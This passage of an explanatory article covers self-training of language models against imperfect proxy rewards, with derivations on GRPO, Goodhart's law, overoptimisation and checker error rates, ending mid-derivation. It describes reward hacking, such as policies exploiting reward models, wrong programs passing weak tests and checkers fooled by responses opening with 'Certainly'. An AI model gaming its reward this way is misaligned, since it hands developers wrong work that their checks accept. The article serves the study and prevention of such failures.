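# When self-training against an imperfect reward keeps improving a model and when it degrades it

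## The self-training loop, the proxy reward and the true objective

Self-training methods improve a machine learning model using its own outputs. In the usual loop for large language models, the model answers a set of prompts, an automatic procedure scores the answers, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then answers a new set of prompts. Developers use such loops for mathematics, programming and general helpfulness, largely because a score from a program or a second model costs far less than a human-written solution.

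The weak point of a self-training loop is the score it trains on. Developers want correct programs and useful, honest answers, but they can seldom compute whether an output meets that standard, so they use a substitute score that usually agrees with what they want. Some loops keep improving the model for thousands of steps this way. Others level off, and some improve the model for a while and then make it worse than it was at the start.

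### One round of the loop

Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution. For a prompt x, the policy π gives each possible output y a probability π(y|x), and training shifts those probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the settings for one large run, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step went as follows.

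1. The policy writes 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, 512 in all.
2. A program compares each final answer with a known one, or runs the code against test cases, and also checks the format.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that better-scoring outputs become more probable.
4. The next step starts from the changed policy, with new questions. The run lasted 10,400 steps.

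(Sampling ran slightly behind training. The policy wrote 8,192 outputs at a time, enough for 16 updates.)

For the update, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is a policy gradient method: it pushes the log-probability of each output up or down in proportion to a number known as the advantage. To get the advantage, GRPO compares an output's reward with the rewards of the other outputs for the same prompt:

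$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs pass and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one output had passed, its advantage would be +3.87. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, their rewards don't differ, so the prompt contributes nothing. The formula's only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including incorrect outputs.

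In best-of-N with retraining, the policy draws N outputs for each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest score, and supervised training teaches the model to imitate the kept outputs. DeepSeek did something similar midway through training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the company sampled candidates from an intermediate model, kept the best, added other material to make about 800,000 examples, and retrained on the full set.

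A developer can also keep every output that meets a criterion, typically a correct final answer, and train on all of them with equal weight. This discards failing outputs, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters did clearly better when the filtered outputs were continually sampled from the current policy than when they all came from the starting model. The gap appeared only late in training, once the current policy had drifted away from the starting one.

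### Two rewards and a distance

The *true reward* measures what the developer wants, but training usually has no access to it, so the loop optimises a substitute score, the *proxy reward*. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states the premise behind every such loop, which is that raising the expected value of a good proxy should also raise the expected true reward.

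Judging a loop also requires a measure of how far the policy has moved. The starting point for that measurement is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before training, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the policy hadn't changed, and 0.637 if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence doesn't depend on whether A is the right answer.

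Many loops penalise this distance by maximising the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted more than how far it moved from the base model overall.

### How proxies depart from the truth

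Unit tests are the standard proxy for working code. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a finite set of tests does not establish correctness on every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that 8.82% of outputs in its experiment collected reward through gaps in weak test suites, and close to half of those were genuinely wrong programs. Three unrelated base models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training.

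For qualities that no program can test, such as helpfulness, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The reward model then gives each answer a single score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reducing many-sided preferences to one number makes the reward model rely on surface features that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. A policy can often produce those features more easily than it can produce a better answer. The reward model is also least reliable on outputs unlike its training data, and strong optimisation tends to find such outputs.

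When there is no answer key, the model's own answers can stand in for one. In test-time reinforcement learning, the method of *TTRL* (2025), the policy answers each question 64 times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and outputs that match it earn reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways the label can be wrong. The policy's most common answer may be false, in which case drawing more samples only makes the false label more certain. Or the policy's most common answer may be right but come second to another answer in a small sample, which more samples would fix. When a false answer wins the vote, training rewards it, so its share of the vote can grow in later rounds, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates.

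### From monetary targets to reward models

The general worry is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant it as a throwaway line and never expected people to use it seriously. In 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

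Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, interpreted the remark as a claim about optimisation. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms: *regressional*, *extremal*, *causal* and *adversarial*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them. The first two bear directly on self-training. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest-scoring output selects partly for luck as well as quality. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes outputs outside the range where the correlation held. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured the effect in language models, using a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for the true objective.

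DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit them in large runs. The company had little choice but to use a preference-based reward for general helpfulness, so it applied that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement learning stage.

### Four courses the true reward can take

Nobody observes the true reward directly, so all the evidence here relies on a better approximation of it than the proxy reward, such as a held-out benchmark, a stricter checker or a gold reward model. By these measures, self-training runs follow four broad patterns.

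The first is sustained gain, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

In a plateau, true reward rises and then levels off. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly passed responses that opened with "Certainly". Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A plateau can also occur without a faulty checker. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that its method kept producing gains over five rounds, but that they shrank each round, which it interprets as a sign of an upper bound.

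These loops have a bad reputation because performance can rise and then fall. In the same five-round test, two older filter-and-retrain methods, STaR and ReST-EM, first improved a small model's accuracy on medical questions and then reduced it. The researchers suspect overfitting to easy examples. With DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on CodeForces programming problems fell. This is *overoptimisation* in the strict sense, where the proxy reward and the true objective move in opposite directions. The medical result shows that a fall in performance is not enough on its own to diagnose overoptimisation.

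A model declines immediately when the reward favours wrong outputs over right ones from the start. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted the test verdicts by controlled amounts. The model collapsed when the corrupted checker accepted wrong programs more often than right ones. Too much training per round can also make a model worse than it was at the start. In a speech-model experiment in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), making 50 passes over the self-labelled data between labelling rounds reduced one accuracy measure from about 0.45 to about 0.24, while 10 passes kept the loop stable.

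No settled theory covers all of this. As of September 2026, there was still no unified account of why the loop degrades, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026).

### Better than what?

"Improving" in these comparisons means earning a higher true reward than the starting model on prompts outside the training set, with the same number of attempts. Comparing a model with the previous round is not enough, since a loop can recover from a bad round and still be below its starting point. Even the starting model can be too weak a baseline. Gupta and Joshi recount a case in which purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Comparing against a run with random rewards is an easy way to find out how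 much of a gain comes from the proxy.

Training can also raise a model's average score without giving it a new ability. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

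A self-training loop can only reinforce outputs that appear in its samples. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 samples contains a success about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, that chance falls to 0.16%, and the loop hardly ever has a success to reinforce.

In *KARL* (2026), however, researchers trained an agent for three rounds, after which its best score in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. They take this as evidence of new capability. Sixteen attempts is a fairly small budget (the 29 problems above needed up to 64), so the base model might have caught up with more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails when both have the same large sampling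 budget.

### What a practitioner can set

Most of the levers are ordinary training settings, and published runs differ widely in them. Here are two from DeepSeek, both using GRPO.

| Setting | DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Reward model | Rules and test cases |
| Outputs per prompt | 64 | 16 |
| Outputs per update | 1,024 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
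| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Longest output (tokens) | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |

The learning rate sets the size of each update and, together with the number of updates and β, determines how far the policy ends up from its starting point. In best-of-N, N has a similar effect, because a larger N selects harder for proxy reward. The practitioner also decides when to stop and whether to renew the reward signal. In a separate iterative experiment, *DeepSeekMath* retrained the reward model between rounds on fresh outputs from the policy, with 10% of older data mixed in, because the old reward model might no longer be adequate for the changed policy.

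The practitioner can also choose the proxy reward, but cannot directly set how well it agrees with the true objective. That agreement depends on which outputs the policy currently produces, so the practitioner has to keep measuring it as the policy changes.

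## Checking that the proxy agrees with the true objective on the model's own outputs

For an idealised version of the loop, a short calculation shows how the true reward responds as training changes the policy's outputs.

Take one prompt. Write R(y) for the true reward of output y, P(y) for its proxy reward and π₀ for the starting policy. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by e^{bP(y)} and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

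$$\pi_b(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{bP(y)}}{Z(b)},\qquad Z(b)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{bP(y)}$$

The number b measures optimisation pressure. At b = 0 the policy is unchanged, and as b grows it concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on the standard result that this reweighting is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with b = 1/β. Real training only gets near that optimum.

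### The covariance identity

The logarithm of π_b(y) is ln π₀(y) + bP(y) − ln Z(b). The derivative of ln Z(b) is the current mean proxy reward, E_b[P], so each log-probability changes at the rate P(y) − E_b[P]. Outputs that score above the current average gain probability and the others lose it. Weighting those changes by the true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{db}E_b[R]=\sum_y \pi_b(y)\,R(y)\,\big(P(y)-E_b[P]\big)=\mathrm{Cov}_b(R,P)$$

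True reward rises when its covariance with the proxy reward is positive under the *current* policy, and falls when that covariance is negative. The covariance under the starting policy gives only the initial rate of change in true reward.

Replacing R with P turns the right-hand side into the variance of the proxy, which is never negative. Mean proxy reward therefore rises whether or not the true reward does, so a rising training curve is not evidence that self-training is improving the model.

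The covariance is also the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The correlation decides the direction, but a proxy that barely separates the policy's outputs moves the true reward slowly even if the correlation is perfect. (For a pass/fail checker, the covariance is p(1 − p) times Youden's index, where p is the share of correct outputs.)

With many prompts, the slope is the average of the covariances *within* each prompt, because training shifts probability only among answers to the same prompt. A proxy that gives high scores to answers on easy prompts and low scores to answers on hard ones can therefore correlate strongly with correctness across a pooled dataset but be useless for choosing between two answers to the same prompt.

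In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derived the same covariance condition for soft best-of-n. This method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with odds that grow exponentially with proxy reward. The true reward peaks at the setting where the covariance reaches zero.

### A proxy that starts well and ends badly

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A is useless, B is good, and C is a rare output that the proxy scores highly but the developer would hate.

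| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | −2 | 2 |

The correlation between the rewards under the starting policy is about 0.73, which most teams would be happy with. Here is what happens as b increases.

| b | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
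| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.12 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.51 | −0.58 | −0.75 |

At first nearly all the policy's probability is on A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly, and training moves probability from A to B. Once little probability remains on A, training mainly moves probability from B to C, which the proxy wrongly ranks above B. The covariance changes sign at b = 1.24, where the true reward peaks at 0.63, because the mix of outputs has changed while both reward functions have stayed the same. By b = 2.25 the true reward is back to its starting value of 0.47, although the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is only 0.6 nats.

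Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the mean true reward has at most one turning point under this kind of reweighting, for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. If we add a fourth output D with a starting probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 5, the mean true reward has two turning points. It rises, falls to about −1.4 at b = 6, and climbs again to 2.8 at b = 10. There is a single peak if the average true reward at each proxy score rises and then falls as the score increases. That is probably the common case, but it depends on the proxy and has to be checked.

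### Rounds with the same proxy add up

Suppose one round reweights the policy by e^{b₁P} and the next reweights the result by e^{b₂P}. The two factors multiply, so the policy after both rounds is proportional to π₀(y)e^{(b₁+b₂)P(y)}. So four rounds at b = 1 produce the same policy as one round at b = 4.

In the example, one round raises the true reward from 0.47 to 0.62. Three more rounds with identical settings lower it to −0.58, even though none of them applies more pressure than the first.

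The policy's movement accumulates across rounds only if each round measures its KL penalty from the latest policy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that with the reference fixed at the initial policy, every round searches for the best policy near the same starting point, whereas updating the reference limits each step but lets the total movement grow. If the reference and β stay fixed and the first round fully converges, a second round would change nothing.

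Resetting the reference i times at strength β therefore has the same theoretical optimum as one long run at β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether the two are equivalent in practice by lowering the penalty to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resetting the reference. The paper suggests that a reset penalty holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. The theoretical equivalence describes the optimum that the rounds approach, but real runs stop short of each optimum, so their results also depend on the path training takes.

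Shu and colleagues point out that a fixed set of samples cannot represent outputs it doesn't contain, and that extra training passes don't fix this. A batch of 16 samples from the starting policy has only a 15% chance of containing C. That chance rises to 47% after one exact round at b = 1, and to 86% after two. So in a loop that resamples, C may be absent from the first batches and then appear in most of the later ones.

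### Why no proxy is safe against every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no proxy rules out reward hacking. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones, which give no training signal, and ones that rank every policy in the same order as the true reward.

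The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in the output probabilities. With three outputs, the possible policies form a triangle. Policies with equal true reward lie along parallel lines, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel to each other, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

A proxy can rank every output correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.8 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2.2. A policy that always gives the middle output has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that picks the worst or the best output with equal probability has an average true reward of 0.9 and an average proxy reward of 1.1, so the worse policy has the higher proxy reward.

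Skalse and colleagues also showed that considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help. Considering only a finite list of policies does, because there is then always some useful proxy that is unhackable. In their example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning both of the other rooms.

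Training on a hackable proxy may never find the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of hackability arguably too strict. If a proxy ranks all outputs correctly, its covariance with the true reward can't be negative under any policy, so by the covariance identity, exponential reweighting never lowers the true reward, even though the proxy is formally hackable. For a training run, only the part of policy space it passes through matters.

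### A guarantee from correlation and distance

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned that observation into a bound. They start from the correlation r between the two rewards under the reference policy, which must be positive, and ask how far it can protect a new policy π. Distance here means the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

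First standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them R̂ and P̂. The difference P̂ − rR̂ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise its mean only by shifting probability, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a given shift can achieve:

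$$E_\pi[\hat P-r\hat R]=\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))(\hat P(y)-r\hat R(y))\le\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Rearranging gives the guarantee:

$$\frac{E_\pi[R]-E_{\pi_0}[R]}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{E_\pi[P]-E_{\pi_0}[P]}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right)$$

A gain in proxy reward counts as real once it exceeds a penalty for distance, and a higher correlation makes that penalty smaller.

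In the A/B/C example, the divergence at b = 1 is 0.28, and the bound guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least 0.11. The actual rise is 0.15. At b = 2, the divergence is 1.62, the guaranteed rise is 0.068 and the actual rise is 0.072. At b = 3, the divergence is 7.8, and the bound guarantees only that the true reward has fallen by no more than 0.38. The actual fall is 0.35. An example with only three outputs is an unusually favorable test, and the bound is often much looser.

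The bound also guarantees little improvement when the correlation is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of true reward, can't exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times the square root of the divergence. That multiplier is 0.43 for r = 0.73 and 0.15 for r = 0.3. They also construct cases in which another policy scores higher on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy produces outputs that the reference policy never would.

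The choice of divergence matters because KL divergence penalizes the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared penalizes the ratio itself. If an output becomes 100 times more likely, the logarithm is only 4.6. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the spread across random seeds for KL, so this experiment is much clearer evidence for using some penalty than for switching from KL to chi-squared.

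For agents that act over many steps, the distance from the reference policy should cover the situations the policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. In a simulator of insulin dosing, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy could stay close to the reference at every step and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the change in choices did not improve on the reference, but penalising the change in visited states and actions came close to the results of training on the true reward.

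### Alignment multiplied by signal strength

The same covariance appears in loops that filter the policy's outputs and retrain on them. Russo (2026) gives an exact analysis of these loops in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

If P(y) is the chance that output y passes, the new policy gives y the probability π₀(y)P(y)/E[P]. Its mean true reward changes by Cov(R, P)/E[P]. Selecting on the true reward itself (passing each output with probability R(y), for rewards between 0 and 1) would change it by Var(R)/E[R]. Dividing one by the other gives Russo's result for a single step:

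$$\frac{\text{gain from the proxy}}{\text{gain from the true reward}}=\mathrm{Corr}(R,P)\times\frac{\sigma_P/E[P]}{\sigma_R/E[R]}$$

The correlation measures how well the proxy and true rewards align. The other factor compares their signal strength, which is how much each reward varies across the policy's outputs relative to that reward's mean.

Selecting outputs with an imperfect proxy can raise the mean true reward more than selecting with the true reward itself. For example, if three equally likely outputs have true rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, selecting in proportion to true reward raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.513. A proxy that passes only outputs with a true reward above 0.55 raises it to 0.6. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.87, but its standard deviation relative to its mean is 8.7 times that of the true reward, so its gain in mean true reward is 7.5 times as large.

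Raising the threshold too far backfires when outcomes involve luck. Russo simulated 100 options, of which one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9 and the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favoured the reliable option and did much better than selecting on the true reward. Very high thresholds favoured the erratic options, and the improvement turned negative.

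Selecting on the true reward is safe but can be very slow. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, Russo calculates that one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The relative improvement from exact conditioning on true success equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies at each step, so a policy that changes little also improves little. With a proxy, this divergence measures only the improvement in *proxy* success.

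### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, but accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write, no matter how accurately it ranks them. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

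They applied this to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, treating a strong reward model as the true objective. They trained five proxies on different mixes of preference data, normalised the scores to a common scale, and built a sixth proxy that ranked every pair correctly but gave them scores that were closer together. Three of the six proxies show the pattern.

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on outside data |
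|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on outside data | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect ranker improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy outperformed training on the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two, which was the highest. The negative correlation partly reflects the deliberately handicapped model, and six proxies are too few to settle a general relationship.

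Low accuracy still hurts a run eventually. Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levelled off sooner when they trained with a proxy, and could then fall. Proxies that did well on outside data but ranked the policy's own outputs badly were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking. Choosing a proxy by its benchmark score on other models' outputs would have favoured them.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. One induced the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true objective.

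GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the score differences for a prompt. But this also magnifies small differences, whether they are signal or noise, so the proxy still has to separate good outputs from bad ones clearly.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Exponential reweighting treats a rare output like any other. Policy gradient training does not, and Shang and colleagues used the difference to sort reward errors by their effect. If every output has its own adjustable score (a *logit*, which a softmax turns into a probability), the score changes at the rate π(y)(P(y) − E[P]). The extra factor of π(y) means that rare outputs move slowly at first. The slope of the true reward then becomes

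$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(R(y)-E[R])\,(P(y)-E[P])$$

In the A/B/C example, C reduces the starting covariance of 0.21 by 0.037. In the policy gradient version, it reduces the starting covariance of 0.12 by only 0.0004, so C is easy to overlook at the start of a policy gradient run.

Shang and colleagues classify two kinds of error as benign: a wrong score that still falls below the policy's initial average, and a wrong score on an output the policy is very unlikely to write. Training generally doesn't make outputs of the first kind more likely. For the second kind, they prove that if the mis-scored outputs are rare enough, training on the proxy and training on the truth produce nearly the same policy up to a chosen time. The maximum probability these outputs can have shrinks exponentially with that time. With unit-length feature vectors, a reward error of 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, their total probability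 must be below about five in a million for even one unit of training time. A rare error that is benign in a short run can therefore become C in a long one. How bad that gets depends on the tail of the proxy's errors.

Some errors in a proxy reward are beneficial because they keep training from stalling on a mediocre output. Suppose the best output is rare and a mediocre one is common. Policy gradient training on the true reward can shift almost all the probability to the mediocre output, where the gradient nearly vanishes and progress stalls. The main theorem shows that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough, and that a proxy which wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest possible score avoids it. Simulations with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 for the best, mediocre and remaining outputs agreed with the theorem.

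Scoring a bad output above the best one encourages reward hacking. Giving a common bad output a middling score can also stall training through the same mechanism, even though the proxy still ranks the best output first.

How often a model satisfies each part of a task before training can help in deciding whether to give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the model initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed,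 so the starting probabilities are only a rough guide.

*Harm-aware accuracy* adjusts the usual accuracy measure. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected output scores below the policy's average proxy reward, because training would push those outputs down anyway. Across four language models and 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Weighting the examples by how likely the policy was to write them didn't help consistently. On this evidence, no accuracy score is reliable enough to choose a reward model without a trial run.

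### Estimating agreement from a small labelled sample

The covariance identity suggests measuring the slope directly. This requires sampling outputs from the current policy and getting a trusted label for each from a person, a stricter checker or a grader too expensive to use in training. If the labeller sees the proxy score or shares the proxy's weaknesses, the proxy will appear to agree with the true objective more than it does.

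1. Take a few hundred prompts from the training set. Sample 16 outputs for each from the current policy, at the training temperature, and score all of them with the proxy.
2. Pick one output per prompt at random and obtain its true reward R_i.
3. Subtract the prompt's average proxy score from the score of the labelled output. Multiply the result by R_i minus the overall average true reward, and average the products over all prompts.

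$$\hat C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)\,(P_i-\bar P_{x_i})$$

This estimates the average covariance within prompts. One label per prompt is enough because the proxy average needs no labels. Multiplying by 16/15 corrects for including the labelled output in its own average. In a GRPO loop, the advantage can replace P_i − P̄, so the estimate becomes the average of true reward times advantage. The standard error is the standard deviation of the products divided by √n. If the estimate is more than two standard errors above zero, a little more training on this proxy should help.

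Random labelling can miss the outputs that matter most. In the example, a random sample of 100 outputs contains no C 37% of the time, and the proxy then looks flawless. Scoring outputs with the proxy takes little work, so it helps to score a much larger pool, label extra outputs from the top, and weight those labels by the top group's true share of the pool. From 10,000 outputs, a developer might label 50 from the top 1% and 150 from the rest, then give the top group a total weight of 0.01.

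The same labels can be used to predict the effect of further optimization pressure. The estimated mean true reward after an additional δ of reweighting is the average of the labels, with each output weighted by e^{δP} divided by the mean of that factor over the prompt's outputs. HedgeTune, a calibration method by Khalaf and colleagues, similarly uses paired proxy and true scores to find where true reward peaks for best-of-n and related methods. In one of their tests, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, but tuning the selection strength still gained 10% over plain best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

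Such forecasts quickly become less reliable as b increases, because a few high-scoring outputs dominate the average. The effective number of labels is roughly n/(1 + χ²). In the example, 200 labels from the starting policy are equivalent to about 156 for predicting b = 1, 76 for b = 2 and 23 for b = 3. Forecasting one round ahead and then labeling fresh outputs is safer.

The covariance also gets harder to estimate as the peak approaches. At b = 0, 200 random labels give a covariance of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.03, which is clearly positive. At b = 1, the covariance is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, and it would take about 490 labels to put it two standard errors above zero. If the labelling budget is too small to determine the sign, the remaining gain is probably small too. In this example, the true reward could rise by less than 0.01 but fall by more than 1.

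## Judging how much error in a pass/fail checker the loop can bear

A pass/fail checker can err by rejecting a correct output or accepting a wrong one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. For a pass/fail checker, the covariance that sets the direction of training has the same sign as J. This suggests that a loop can bear a lot of error, though whether it can depends on the kind of error.

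### The equation for random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Ali Rad and colleagues worked out how fast GRPO changes the share of wrong outputs when the checker's errors are random. Their model uses one probability of passing for all correct outputs and a separate one for all wrong outputs.

Take one prompt and let w be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong. The mean reward q and its standard deviation σ are

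$$q=\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-w)+\mathrm{FPR}\,w=\mathrm{TPR}-Jw,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

After GRPO normalises the rewards, a correct output gets an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ = Jw/σ, and a wrong one gets (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − w)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.

A policy gradient step lowers the log-odds of a wrong output by the learning rate η times w(1 − w) times that gap. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in another factor of w(1 − w), which gives

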